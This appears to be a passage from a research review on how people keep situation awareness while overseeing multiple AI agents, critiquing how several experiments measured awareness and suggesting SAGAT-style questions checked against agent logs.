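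This approach still depends on reviewers who know the work well enough to judge it. Reviewers who see only occasional samples may gradually lose that knowledge, so the argument for regular practice without AI applies here too.

### How the experiments measured awareness

None of the four controlled experiments used SAGAT or SPAM. Most of the evidence about awareness in ParallelPilot and Sidecar came from participants' ratings. Chang and colleagues counted the errors left in the spreadsheet, and Dissanayake and colleagues counted the defects fixed, but both counts measure performance rather than awareness. People who missed defects were still highly confident, which is a good reason not to rely on ratings alone.

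Objective questions would be easy to add, because software already records what agents do. During a SAGAT freeze, experimenters could ask which of three agents is waiting, what each has changed and which changes will conflict. They could then check the answers against the logs.

Two of the experiments were entirely about programming, and half of the participants in a third made web apps. All used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about a radiologist or compliance officer who oversees AI for years.

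None of these teams reports deriving its interface from a GDTA. Long and colleagues built their dashboard around five activities developers already used to cope with several agents, such as planning and keeping logs. With a GDTA, they would have started from developers' goals and asked what developers need to know to judge whether an agent is doing the right work. The dashboard helped least with that judgment.
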